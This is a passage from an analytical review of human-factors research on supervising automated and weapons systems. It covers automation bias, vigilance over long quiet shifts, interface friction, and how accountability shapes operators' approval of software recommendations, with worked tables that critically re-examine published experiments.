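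This isn't evidence that time pressure causes automation bias. Participants knew that the automatic plan would be valid but imperfect, and with 90 seconds left, it was often sensible to ask for it. The new orders also made people redo work, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having less time from that of having more to do. Several participants said afterward that they should have used the planner but had been too flustered to think of it. Others refused to use it because they didn't know its algorithm.

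The person who scored best in the high-pressure scenario requested the automatic plan and then reassigned a pair of missiles. One person's result proves little, but it suggests that hurried operators should be able to edit a proposal. An operator who can only approve or reject must either accept a known flaw or start again with 90 seconds left.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

To reduce deference to recommendations, a designer could ask operators for a decision before showing them the recommendation. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., *Scientific Reports*, 2024) reports two experiments that used this sequence in a simulated drone-strike task. Participants judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian and chose whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion, and they chose again. The robot's opinions were random, but when it disagreed,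 participants still usually reversed their decisions, which made them substantially less accurate. It made no detectable difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

The task deliberately left people unsure of what they had seen, and some willingness to reconsider is reasonable when another observer disagrees. Whether reversing does harm depends on how good the advice is. Suppose that a person is right 70% of the time in a choice between two answers, and gives way in 60% of disagreements. Suppose also that the person's mistakes and the software's are unrelated. Then:

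| Software is right | Person wrongly gives way | Person rightly gives way | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 21% of decisions | 9% of decisions | 58% |
| 90% of the time | 4% of decisions | 16% of decisions | 82% |

The person behaves the same way in both rows, but this behavior loses 12 percentage points with random advice and gains 12 with good advice. So a designer can't judge a "decide first" interface by counting reversals. The designer needs to know whether people reverse their decisions more often when the advice is right than when it is wrong, and a test with random advice can't show that.

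The experiments undermine the idea that committing to an answer protects people from later advice, but the first answer still records an independent judgment that the interface can use. When the operator and the software disagree, the interface could require evidence that neither had considered, such as a newer image, before the operator can change the first answer. For weapons, it could require new evidence only for a change from "hold" to "attack", so the operator could still switch to "hold" on advice alone. With random advice, this rule would lead to more missed targets and fewer wrong strikes.

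Operators who decide before seeing the recommendation take as long as they would alone, so this order loses most of the time a recommendation saves. It works better for identification, where the operator can often take a minute, than for a veto with a countdown.

### Adding friction

Designers use "friction" to mean steps that deliberately slow an action down. An interface might require a written reason for each approval, make the operator open the source image before the approval button works, or prevent the operator from approving several proposals with one click.

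The experimental support for such steps is mixed at best. Skitka's "Verify" labels and instructions didn't reliably reduce errors, but participants could ignore them. Operators can't ignore a button that stays gray until they open the image, though they may open it without looking at it. Gegoff's students usually answered correctly when they were required to answer a question about the displayed information. This suggests asking operators for something they can supply only by looking, such as which way the boat in the image is heading.

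A written reason is easier to fake. After a few dozen approvals, an operator can simply type "as recommended," and most text boxes will accept it. The Army's board of inquiry criticized Patriot crews' training for its "rote drills," and a confirmation that operators repeat 40 times an hour could easily become just as rote.

Friction also uses up the operator's time. Suppose that an operator handles 40 approvals an hour, half of them changes of route that could go through as one batch:

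| Added step | Extra time per hour | Share of the hour |
|---|---|---|
| A written reason for every approval, 15 seconds each | 600 seconds | 17% |
| A required look at the source image, 6 seconds each | 240 seconds | 7% |
| Separate approval of 20 routes, 5 seconds each instead of 10 seconds for the batch | 90 seconds | 2.5% |
| All three | 930 seconds | 26% |

Requiring the reason and the image for all 40 approvals would raise the operator's busy time from 60% of the hour to 86%, well past the 70% limit, and give the operator a strong incentive to rush the new steps. If only four of the approvals concern identification or weapons, adding these steps only for those four takes 84 seconds, or about 2% of the hour. The interface could also add a step whenever sources conflict, such as when a message is newer than the label it contradicts. Operators can still approve routes in batches, provided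 that the batch leaves out any route that ends in an attack.

Requiring approval can amount to a ban if the approval takes too long. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defense and required its own approval for every engagement. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the delay did no harm that time. A designer who adds an approval step should check that somebody can give the approval before the action becomes useless.

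### Questions from a stopped vehicle

A driverless car that stops and asks remote staff for help is using a form of consent, because it does not move until somebody answers. The risk is that the answer will be wrong, and the wording of the question can make that more likely.

Suppose a car has stopped behind a school bus and displays the question "Are the bus's stop signals on?" to an employee, with buttons for yes and no. Because the lights flash, a single image may show them unlit even when the signals are on. An employee who can't tell has no button to say so. If such questions nearly always turn out to be false alarms, employees will get into the habit of answering "no", just as operators with a good planner get into the habit of approving its plans.

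The bigger problem is that "no" sounds like a refusal but releases the car. An employee who half understands the question and presses "no" to mean "don't go" sends the car past a bus that may be letting children off. Hawley's officer faced the same problem with "ready." Asking "May I pass the bus?" would make "no" the safe answer, but it would also leave the whole judgment to the employee, including anything the camera doesn't show.

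A better version would show the employee several seconds of video and offer four answers about what is visible: flashing lights, an extended stop sign, neither, or not a clear enough view. Only "neither" would let the car move, and the button would be labeled to show that. If the car's cameras had detected flashing lights, the car would stay where it was while a second employee answered the question without seeing the first answer. This might add half a minute to a stop, a minor delay compared with the risk of passing a bus while children are crossing.

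## Keeping attention through long quiet shifts

An approval step works only if the operator is paying attention when a request appears, and on many shifts requests come hours apart. Hart reports that drone pilots' shifts averaged 12 hours in the U.S. Air Force and eight in the Army, and that 92% of the Predator pilots in one study rated themselves moderately to totally bored.

Psychologists call the decline in attention over a watch the vigilance decrement, and they disagree about its cause. Some think watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than the brain can replace them. In a study that Hart describes, blood flow to people's brains fell steadily during vigilance tasks, and they became less responsive. Others think attention drifts because people have too little to do. In simulated air traffic control, people who reported more boredom reacted more slowly.

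The two explanations suggest opposite remedies. If watching exhausts people, they need rest, and extra tasks would tire them sooner, but if it bores them, they need something to do.

### The four-hour experiment

Hart tested 39 people on OPS-USERS, the MIT simulator, in groups of three. Each person supervised a separate team of four vehicles for four hours. Software crashes spoiled the data from nine people, leaving 11 women and 19 men with an average age of 23.

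The mission was very slow. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and there were only four targets, with one becoming detectable at the start of each hour. Participants had magazines, snacks, phones, each other's company and a second monitor with internet access. They earned $125, and the best performer won a $250 gift card.

The planner prompted each person to review the schedule every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Hart expected this to produce three levels of utilization:

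| Prompt every | Expected utilization | Utilization the mission required |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 15% | 2.41% |
| 20 minutes | 10% | 1.69% |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 1.58% |

On average, the mission required 1.87% of the participants' time, or about four and a half minutes in four hours. They actually spent 11.4%, or about 27 minutes, with no significant difference among the three groups. Hart concludes that people with too little to do make work for themselves and settle at a common level of activity. The participants clearly did make work for themselves, but the required work differed by only two minutes between the busiest and quietest groups, so there was little reason to expect their totals to differ.

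The extra work was mostly schedule reviews and new search tasks. The average participant started about 190 schedule reviews unprompted, or one every 76 seconds, and created about 180 unrequested search tasks. All this took about 23 minutes, so the reviews averaged at most about seven seconds each. They were probably closer to fidgeting than to checking the planner's work, although an operator who opens the schedule window that often looks very diligent in a log.

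Hart also filmed the participants and classified what they were doing at each moment:

| State | What counted | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | Watching or using the interface and doing nothing else | 34% |
| Divided | Looking at the interface while eating, stretching, chatting or playing a game on the same screen | 22% |
| Distracted | Not looking at the interface | 44% |

People spent most of their distracted time on phones, homework, email and books. Three raters agreed completely on the five recordings they all coded, so the classification seems reliable as a record of where people were looking. It doesn't measure what they were thinking, so someone who stared at the map while daydreaming would count as directed.

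Directed attention fell significantly over the session. Calculated from Hart's hourly differences, it was about 46% of the time in the first hour, 34% in the second, 27% in the third and 29% in the fourth. The small rise at the end was not significant. Most of the decline came in the first two hours, but even in the first hour participants gave the interface their full attention less than half of the time.

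It is less clear whether people also reacted more slowly as the hours passed. *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013), the journal article on the experiment, reports in its abstract that reaction times "generally decreased" over the four hours, as did directed attention. Read literally, people responded faster while paying less attention. Practice could explain that, but "decreased" may also be a slip for "got worse." Hart's thesis gives only averages for the whole mission, such as 8.6 seconds to answer a prompt to review the schedule and 19 seconds to answer a chat question, so it can't settle this. The abstract is therefore poor evidence either way on whether long shifts slow people down.

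### What the extra activity achieved

Participants who did more in the interface found targets and destroyed hostile ones sooner, but they did worse at tracking targets, which the planner handled mostly by itself. Hart measured utilizations from about 5% to 18%. Across that range, the regression models predict that the destruction score, which runs from 0 to 2, improves by 1.2 points and that the time targets are tracked falls by about eight percentage points.

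According to Hart, tracking was worse because each intervention interrupted the planner and delayed its assignments. Participants with more directed attention had slightly better tracking, possibly because they noticed when a vehicle was about to lose its target. Operators therefore seem to supervise this function best by watching it and rarely intervening, which is hard to do when bored.

These models are based on fewer than 30 people, and they can't show what caused what. A participant who found a target early then had to label, follow and perhaps destroy it, so some of the extra activity may have resulted from success. Tracking also averaged 97%, which left little room for differences between participants.

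More active operators also answered the command center's questions about the mission less accurately (a correlation of −0.50). Hart suggests that boredom had reduced their mental capacity. A simpler possible explanation is that operators who were busy creating search tasks paid less attention to the chat box.

Hart tried to test the Yerkes-Dodson law, the 1908 idea that people perform worst when they have either too little or too much to cope with. The experiment neither confirmed nor disconfirmed the law, because the three groups ended up equally busy. Hart correctly states this in the results section, but concludes elsewhere in the thesis that the law fails for quiet supervisory work.

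A comparison with the earlier ten-minute missions doesn't help much either, because the four-hour mission had only two hostile targets and the ten-minute missions had five each. More than a third of the participants in the four-hour mission destroyed every hostile target, and nobody did in the ten-minute missions. The more worrying result for a designer is that five people in the four-hour mission destroyed none.

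### Whether distraction helps

The thesis doesn't support either part of the interpretation of the experiment popularized by MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, that operators were less bored and performed better with a little distraction. Hart's questionnaire covered how busy, confident and distracted people had felt, but not how bored. Every participant had the same distractions available, so there was no undistracted group for comparison.

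Across the participants, more directed attention went with somewhat better performance at finding and destroying targets. The correlation was weak (0.372, with *p* = 0.056, just short of the usual threshold for significance), but it points away from the popular interpretation. So do the averages for the three clusters into which Hart divided people by how well they destroyed hostile targets:

| Performance | Directed | Divided | Distracted |
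|---|---|---|---|
| High | 38% | 21% | 41% |
| Medium | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| Low | 24% | 20% | 56% |

The case for distraction rests mainly on a few high scorers. The winner gave the interface her full attention 75% of the time and was distracted for 12%. The man in second place scored almost as well, although he spent about two hours arguing about politics with another participant. During the argument, he turned back to his vehicles about 42 times an hour. Whenever he did, the woman he was arguing with also looked away, but to a project on her laptop, and she was not among the top performers.

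The best figure for how much of the time the runner-up was distracted is 37%, though published accounts disagree. Mastracchio and colleagues report almost one third, while Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues report about 45% in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*. The table in Hart's thesis gives 45% directed, 18% divided and 37% distracted attention, and the thesis text also gives 45% for directed attention. Mkrtchyan and colleagues list the same three numbers with the directed and distracted figures swapped, which is almost certainly a copying error.

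Mastracchio and colleagues also write that four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, but Hart's table shows three. The abstract implies at most three, because the winner was distracted for only 12% of the time and its description of the runner-up indicates that this person was not distracted for more than a third of the time either.

The top eight participants were distracted 41% of the time on average, compared with 44% for all participants, and two of the eight were distracted about 70% of the time. So distraction didn't rule out a good score in this experiment, though that doesn't mean it helped.

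The mission was also unusually forgiving. A target that became detectable in the first hour stayed available for up to four hours, so noticing it 90 seconds late hardly affected the score. Looking up every 86 seconds, as the runner-up did, would work much less well with a countdown. Suppose that each look lasts ten seconds and that no sound announces the countdown. The chance that the operator sees it before it ends is then:

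| Countdown | Operator looks every 86 seconds | Operator looks every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 23% | 7% |
| 60 seconds | 81% | 23% |

These are the chances that the operator sees the countdown at all, and in some of those cases the operator would see it too late to make a check. A sound would help, but only with events that the software announces. The operator still has to notice a doubtful schedule or a wrong label without a prompt. Hart's scores don't measure how often people did this, because the experiment didn't deliberately include such mistakes.

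### Judging recommendations for two hours

In another experiment, which comes closer to that question, 131 students supervised four aircraft for two hours on ALOA, the Air Force simulation, with about two tasks a minute. In one task, they counted green diamonds on a map. In another, they checked whether the software had marked only enemy tanks, which looked very similar to friendly ones, and then decided whether to authorize a strike. The software recommended an answer in both tasks but did not act until the student responded. Its recommendations were right about 87% of the time for some students and 60% for others.

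Students' accuracy on the strike task fell over the two hours. The decline fits the idea that watching is tiring, because it came on the task with the harder visual judgment and was worse when less reliable software gave students more mistakes to catch.

As time passed, the students agreed with the software less often on the strike task, and their accuracy also fell. If they had only become better at catching its mistakes, their accuracy would have risen, so they must have been rejecting more correct recommendations (leaving aside any tasks that timed out). Fatigue seems to have made them worse at judging the advice, rather than more likely to approve everything to save effort.

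This makes it harder to detect inattention from approval rates. An operator who rejects more proposals late in a shift may look more independent in the log while making worse decisions. But the students had a new task about every 30 seconds, and an operator who sees one proposal an hour may behave differently.

### Chimes on a timetable

The runner-up's habit of turning back to his vehicles led Mkrtchyan and colleagues to add an alert to the simulator. Each alert was four short, doorbell-like chimes, meant to prompt operators to switch their attention back and forth. The number of alerts rose and fell in a regular wave over four hours. Nine MIT students did two sessions on different days, one with the chimes and one without. They wore wireless headphones so they could hear the chimes anywhere in the room.

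The chimes made no significant difference to performance, utilization or attention, though average scores were slightly lower with them. Some participants said the chimes confused them because they couldn't see why they needed a reminder to pay attention when they had been using the system for some time.

There was little distraction to reduce in this experiment. Participants' attention was directed 64% of the time and distracted only 12%, compared with 34% and 44% in Hart's experiment. Mkrtchyan and colleagues point out that their participants were less prone to boredom than the average American. They also earned more per session than Hart's participants, weren't allowed to make phone calls, and had cameras pointed at them.

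Different definitions of "distracted" may account for part of the gap. Mkrtchyan and colleagues counted people who were not physically positioned to see the interface, while Hart also counted people reading email on the second monitor.

One participant may have benefited from the chimes. He was the most distracted of the nine, at 31% in the session with chimes, and the only one whose attention rose and fell significantly with the number of alerts. He scored above the group's average with chimes and below it without them. His own score was lower with chimes than without, but the session with chimes was his first, so practice could explain the difference. Even if the chimes had no effect on anyone, testing nine people separately at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant result about 37% of the time.

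### Alerts that follow the operator's behavior

The participants' complaint suggests that an alert should depend on what the operator is doing. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) tested alerts of this kind with 25 students, most of them in military training programs. Each student commanded a simulated mission to protect a convoy, with three computer-controlled operators flying three drones. An eye tracker recorded where the student was looking. If the student missed an important change, such as the loss of a drone, for three seconds, the display added a message, a change of color or a flashing box. It added nothing if the student was already looking at the right place.

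Students performed significantly better with the cues. In interviews, 88% said they hadn't noticed the cues, so the cues were less annoying than the chimes. The order of the two conditions varied between students, and nobody told them which condition was which, so practice or enthusiasm is unlikely to explain the improvement.

However, Jei and colleagues compared the cues only with a display that had none, so showing the same warnings to everyone, without an eye tracker, might have worked just as well. The two trials were also short and busy. Together they took 40 to 50 minutes, and the researchers called students away during each one to do other tasks, to imitate interruptions in a command center. The cues helped people catch up after an interruption, which is a different problem from staying alert for hours when nothing happens.

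Gaze is also an imperfect sign of attention. Students who looked longer and more often at the critical areas of the display tended to perform worse, perhaps because they were struggling to understand what they saw. An eye tracker would also register a look at a warning even if the operator didn't take it in. The equipment can fail too. Two of the 25 students each lost a trial because the researchers couldn't calibrate the tracker properly.

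Other signals might help when operators are looking in the right place but their minds are elsewhere. In a 50-minute test of continuous attention, people's average performance held steady but their performance became more variable, and the more it varied, the longer their blinks were. Hart describes an experiment in which electrodes at two places on the scalp tracked minute-by-minute changes in alertness. But each session lasted only 28 minutes, and wearing electrodes for 12 hours is a lot to ask of an operator.

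A simple rule might provide most of the help an operator needs to stay attentive during a quiet shift on OPS-USERS. The interface could sound an alert when an important chat message stays unread for 30 seconds or nobody has looked at the map for five minutes. The alert should include its reason, such as "Message about contact 14 unread," so that the operator knows what to do.

Such a system has two weaknesses that better sensors won't fix. It can draw attention only to changes that the software recognizes as important, so a brittle planner that overlooks a problem won't send an alert about it. And an operator who trusts the alerts may stop watching between them, over-relying on them as participants did on the monitoring aid in Skitka's experiment.

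### Shorter watches

Designers can also shorten each watch. Hart cites two studies of simulated air traffic control in which people took longer to spot conflicts and missed more of them over two hours. In the four-hour experiment, most of the decline in directed attention had also occurred by about the two-hour mark. If breaks fully restored attention, four one-hour watches would keep directed attention near 46%, instead of an average of 34%. The experiment didn't test this, and real breaks probably restore less.

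Short shifts alone are not enough. Hart reports that Predator crews were still tired and bored on four-hour shifts, and attributes the fatigue mainly to a chronic lack of sleep. Leaving two hours earlier won't help a crew much if it arrives short of sleep. Hourly rotation also can't make up for missing days off, and MIT News quotes a former squadron commander who says that missions can run for months without a day of rest.

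Each change of watch also creates a risk, because the new operator hasn't seen what led up to the current situation. If a proper handover takes five minutes, hourly changes use about 8% of the time. A rushed handover may leave out an important fact, such as the previous operator's doubt about a label.

Two operators could also take turns on watch during quiet periods. On average, a team of vehicles in Hart's experiment needed less than 2% of an operator's time, so one operator could watch both teams for an hour while the other rested nearby, and they could divide the vehicles again when activity picked up. The person on watch would have more to do and the other would get a real break, which addresses both explanations of the vigilance decrement. This arrangement would fail if both teams needed help before the resting operator had caught up. It also needs two trained people on duty, which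 a manager who wants to cut staff may see as wasteful.

### Useful work for quiet periods

Since operators will find something to do anyway, the interface could offer them something useful. Hart suggests adaptive automation, which would hand tasks back to the operator when little is happening. The choice of tasks matters, because the work that people invented for themselves in the experiment seems to have helped the search but disturbed the tracking.

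It is probably safer to offer tasks in which the operator reviews the mission without changing the schedule. In OPS-USERS, the operator could compare each target's label with the latest messages, look at an old image again, or add a line to the notes for the next watch. Unlike a crossword, which might keep the operator equally awake, these tasks refresh the knowledge needed to judge a recommendation.

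The secondary work also has to be easy to drop. People who supervised four or eight robots in a simulated game of capture the flag took longer to switch between different tasks when the robots were more automated. So each secondary task should take less than a minute and appear on the same screen as the map. The interface should save the operator's progress when they leave the task, and clear the task away when the planner has an urgent proposal.

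No experiment described here has tested these tasks. Operators could easily come to do them by rote, as they do routine approvals, especially if a manager counts completed checks. The tasks may also add to fatigue if the students' decline on the strike task came from the effort of difficult visual judgments, so operators should be able to skip them.

### Choosing people who cope with boredom

People in these experiments differed so much that selecting the right staff looks attractive. Cummings told MIT News that the winner of the four-hour experiment was "the person we'd like to clone for a boring, low-workload environment." She was a 19-year-old student whom an ordinary recruiter of drone pilots might well have turned down, because she didn't play video games, had no military experience and wasn't very comfortable with computers.

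The evidence for any particular trait is weak. Participants who played video games at least once a week were slower to destroy hostile targets or destroyed fewer of them, and Hart concludes that gamers need constant stimulation. But only ten participants played that often, and they were not significantly different from the others at finding or tracking targets. In the earlier ten-minute missions, people with gaming experience cooperated more with the planner's prompts, and this cooperation was associated with better performance. Excluding gamers might therefore rule out people who do well when the shift becomes busy.

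Hart also calls for research on whether women are better at this kind of work, since four of the 11 women (36%) were top performers, compared with four of the 19 men (21%). If one man had replaced one woman in the top group, the shares would have been 27% of the women and 26% of the men. Military experience looks a little more promising, because six of the top eight had it, compared with 43% of all participants. But with several traits to compare and only eight top performers, one trait could easily stand out by chance.

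Personality tests don't predict performance much better. MIT News reports that a personality survey in the same experiment found conscientiousness to be common among the top performers. Hart doesn't mention such a survey and recommends psychological profiles for future work, so the finding may come from later testing. Mkrtchyan and colleagues did give a personality test in the chime experiment, and conscientiousness correlated only marginally with performance in the sessions without chimes. Boredom proneness scores didn't predict performance, and the best and worst performers had the same score.

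Cummings also worries that conscientious people may hesitate to fire a weapon. This could delay the response to an incoming missile, but a designer may want that hesitation in the person who approves attacks on boats that might be friendly.

*Boredom, Technology, and Attention*, a preprint on people who monitor automated systems, gives another reason to doubt the standard questionnaires. Undergraduates did dull everyday activities and reported when they became bored. Some were bored within one minute, while others took up to 17. Questionnaires about their general tendency to boredom and their current mood didn't consistently predict this time, but the students' own estimates of it were more reliable. Such estimates may help in planning a volunteer's breaks, but they are less useful for hiring because applicants have a reason to overstate their patience.

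How someone feels on the day may matter more than their personality. In the two-hour experiment on judging recommendations, personality traits didn't predict performance, but students who were more distressed did worse in the harder conditions. Supervisors might therefore prevent more mistakes by asking operators how they are before a shift, and changing the roster if needed without penalizing honest answers, than by using a personality test. An employer choosing between applicants could use a full-length trial shift on the real interface, which is expensive but measures the ability that the questionnaires are meant to predict.

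## Making someone accountable for each decision

An operator who is awake, has enough time and can read the screen may still approve a bad plan because the decision doesn't feel like theirs. In the best-known statement of this worry, a 2006 paper, Cummings warned that an interface can become a moral buffer between users and the harm they cause. The idea is related to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for switching off one's self-criticism in order to do something reprehensible. Disengagement happens in a person's mind, but the buffer that makes it easier is an object or procedure, which a designer can change.

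### The moral buffer argument

According to this argument, launching a missile from 1,000 miles away is easier because the operator doesn't see the people it kills. If the software acts on its own and explains little, users also start to treat it as an agent with intentions, and if it is usually right, they treat it as an authority too. Operators who think the software is in charge, and who handle only a small part of the mission, then feel less responsible for what happens. They approve attacks with less thought and can blame the computer afterward.

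Cummings's main civilian example is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers wanted doctors only to consult it, but an overworked doctor who has seen many accurate predictions might let it decide, and then feel that the computer had turned off the life support. Cummings also criticizes a missile-planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, because the dog made planning an attack feel like a game. She gives no evidence that the dog changed anyone's decision, and her APACHE example describes what could happen rather than what doctors did.

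For the effect of distance, Cummings relies on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for mistakes on a memory test. (The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake.) Cummings writes that 70% of participants refused when the learner was in sight, compared with 35% when the learner was out of contact. Milgram's own results, with 40 people in each condition, were slightly different:

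| Position of the learner | Participants who stopped before the highest shock |
|---|---|
| In another room, heard only pounding on the wall | 35% |
| In another room, with audible protests | 37.5% |
| In the same room | 60% |
| In the same room, with the participant holding the learner's hand on a shock plate | 70% |

The 70% figure is for the condition with physical contact, and the figure for a learner merely in sight is 60%. That is still far above 35%, so Cummings's point holds. But hearing the protests made almost no difference, and none of the conditions resembles watching a stranger on video. A designer therefore can't use Milgram's results to estimate how much a camera feed would reduce the effect of distance.

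Cummings also cites the military historian Dave Grossman, who found that many soldiers refused to kill hand to hand but virtually none refused to fire from far away. Some of that reluctance may be fear, since hand-to-hand fighting is much more dangerous for the soldier.

Distress among drone crews is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that a screen removes all feeling. In a 2014 survey of 1,084 U.S. Air Force drone operators by Wayne Chappelle and colleagues, about 4% reported symptoms that suggested post-traumatic stress disorder. This is well below the 10% to 18% usually reported for troops returning from the battlefield, but the rate should be lower still if operators felt nothing. Some crew members also describe moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame over an act that violated their own values. They may have watched a man with his family for days before a strike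 and then counted the bodies.

These findings don't refute Cummings, because an operator can approve a strike too easily and still suffer for it later, and long shifts also cause distress. The operator on OPS-USERS, the MIT simulator, is also more remote than a drone crew, who follow one aircraft's camera for hours. The operator sees a target as a symbol in a window that opens briefly. If video restores some of the feeling that distance removes, people who supervise many vehicles will get less of that feeling.

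Some evidence supports the claim that users treat software as a responsible agent. Cummings cites pilots who ask "Why did it do that?" about their autopilot, and interviews with 29 computer science students who held computers at least partly responsible for errors. But people can talk about a machine as if it had intentions without excusing themselves. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes a survey in which most respondents saw some agency in computers, but only some held a computer responsible for its mistakes. It also mentions an experiment in which people gave more blame or credit to a robot that behaved autonomously, even when its autonomy hadn't contributed to the result.

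Cummings's argument also requires that blaming the software leads people to decide carelessly. The closest evidence is a correlation in the monitoring-aid experiment, where students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more wrong directives. They also missed more unannounced events (r = 0.44). No experiment described here tests the whole chain from distance to a careless attack, so the moral buffer remains a plausible hypothesis.

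### What accountability changed in experiments

If people check too little because they don't feel answerable, telling them they will have to justify themselves should help. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a flight-simulator task like the one in their earlier experiment. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who didn't expect to justify anything. Students who expected to justify their response times or joystick tracking didn't show the same reduction in errors.

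Cummings's summary of this experiment leaves out the difference between the groups, which is the most useful part for a designer. People who are held accountable seem to put their effort into whatever they expect to be asked about. A manager who reviews how fast operators answer prompts is therefore probably holding them accountable for the wrong thing.

Research on judgments about other people suggests that accountability works best when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, and don't know what their audience thinks. Someone who knows the boss's opinion can just adopt it. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, summarizes these conditions from a 1999 review but objects that people at work usually do know their audience. For example, an operator whose commander complains about every delayed strike can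 easily guess that delays will need defending.

Professionals have responded less clearly than students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and told some of them that they would be accountable, which had no significant effect. Pilots who said afterward that they had felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever they had been told. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) likewise reports less automation bias among people who perceived themselves as accountable. But careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so neither comparison shows that feeling accountable made people more careful. Pilots are also already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an interview with a psychologist may not have made them feel much more accountable.

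A simulated combat task gave a more encouraging result. In Shah and Bliss (2017), *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among participants who were held accountable.

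Reminding people of their responsibility seems to do less. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring in which telling users that the final decision was theirs didn't help, but replacing a single overall score with separate ratings did. *Check the box!*, a paper on automation bias in hiring, defines responsibility as the duty to do a task and accountability as the obligation to explain and justify a decision. A banner that reads "You are responsible for this decision" states the duty but doesn't lead users to expect that they will have to justify what they decide.

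Wilkins's own experiment shows how accountability can redistribute effort without improving the total. Forty people ran a simulated hospital alongside a software agent that ran another. Half expected an expert to interview them about their strategies, and the others believed a broken hard drive had prevented any recording.

| | Expected an interview | Expected no record |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the software agent | 13.9 | 9.3 |
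| Patients treated by the participant | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients treated by the agent | 58.0 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.6 | 135.8 |

The first three differences were statistically significant, but the difference in the total was not. Participants who expected an interview became more generous, perhaps because generosity is easy to defend. They didn't rate themselves as better prepared to justify their decisions. The task didn't test whether people catch bad advice, so it provides little evidence about automation bias. The lesson for designers is that people may choose the most defensible action over the best one.

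In a weapons system, it isn't obvious which action people will find most defensible. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a study in which participants read about a drone strike that would stop a terrorist attack but endanger a child. They held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it. If operators expect the same reaction from their superiors, accountability could push them toward attacking. Reviewing only refusals and delays would increase that pressure.

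### Adding a second approver

Organizations often respond to a bad decision by requiring a second signature. In Skitka's NASA report, a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. One reason may be that the copilot was supposed to watch for events while working on 75 multiplication problems, and only the pilot could press the buttons. A second approver who also supervises four vehicles would have similarly divided attention.

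People also tend to make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. The NASA report cites a study in which people had to detect brief flashes on a screen, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. Cummings therefore recommends involving as few people as possible in a decision. She adds that the computer may act like another member of the group, so even a lone operator could leave the work to it.

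Suppose one operator catches 35% of wrong recommendations, as the students did in the monitoring-aid experiment. Adding a second operator who is equally careful and makes unrelated mistakes would raise the share to 58%, because an error would get through only if both missed it. But if each relaxes because the other is there and catches only 20%, the pair catches 36%, so doubling the staff adds almost no protection. The operators' mistakes may also be related. The Patriot crews who agreed about the F/A-18, for example, may all have been looking at the same false track.

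A second approver is more likely to help if they check a different source and decide before seeing the first person's decision. For an attack, one person could check the latest image while the other checks the messages and where the "hostile" label came from. Each person would then be solely accountable for their own check.

Sharing an approval doesn't have to divide responsibility for it. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe a formula that other researchers developed for groups. It gives each person a responsibility of

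1/(*N* + 1),

where *N* is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would make this person's choice decisive. If an attack requires two approvals, either person could have stopped it alone. *N* is zero, and each has a responsibility of 1. If one approval is enough and both people approve, then one of them would have to change their answer before the other's mattered, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. An interface that requires both approvals should tell each person that their refusal will stop the attack. They may still feel only half responsible, but at least the screen won't have encouraged them.

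### Measuring what the operator contributes

The formula for groups applies to a single event after it has happened. A designer wants to know in advance how much an operator will usually contribute, and Douer and Meyer developed a measure for this. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a foregone conclusion has an entropy of zero. In the simplest case, where the software gives one of two recommendations and the operator takes one of two actions,

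responsibility = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*).

*H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the operator's action, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the software's recommendation is known. An operator who always follows the software scores 0, because an observer who knows the recommendation can predict exactly what the operator will do. An operator whose actions are unrelated to the recommendation scores 1. The general version of the model measures in the same way how much of the whole system's output the automation leaves undetermined.

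As an illustration, suppose a planner recommends "attack" half the time and "hold" half the time, and the operator departs from each recommendation 5% of the time. The operator also attacks half the time overall, so *H*(*X*) is one bit. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 = 0.29 bits,

and the score is 0.29. The same calculation for other operators gives:

| Departs from the recommendation | Responsibility |
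|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 25% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 1.00 |

The score measures influence, not good judgment. Suppose the planner in this example is wrong 5% of the time, equally often in each direction. An operator who overturns all the wrong recommendations and no others is always right. One who overturns 5% of recommendations at random is right only 90.5% of the time, which is worse than accepting every recommendation. Both operators score 0.29. An operator who did the opposite of every recommendation would score 0, despite never following the software.

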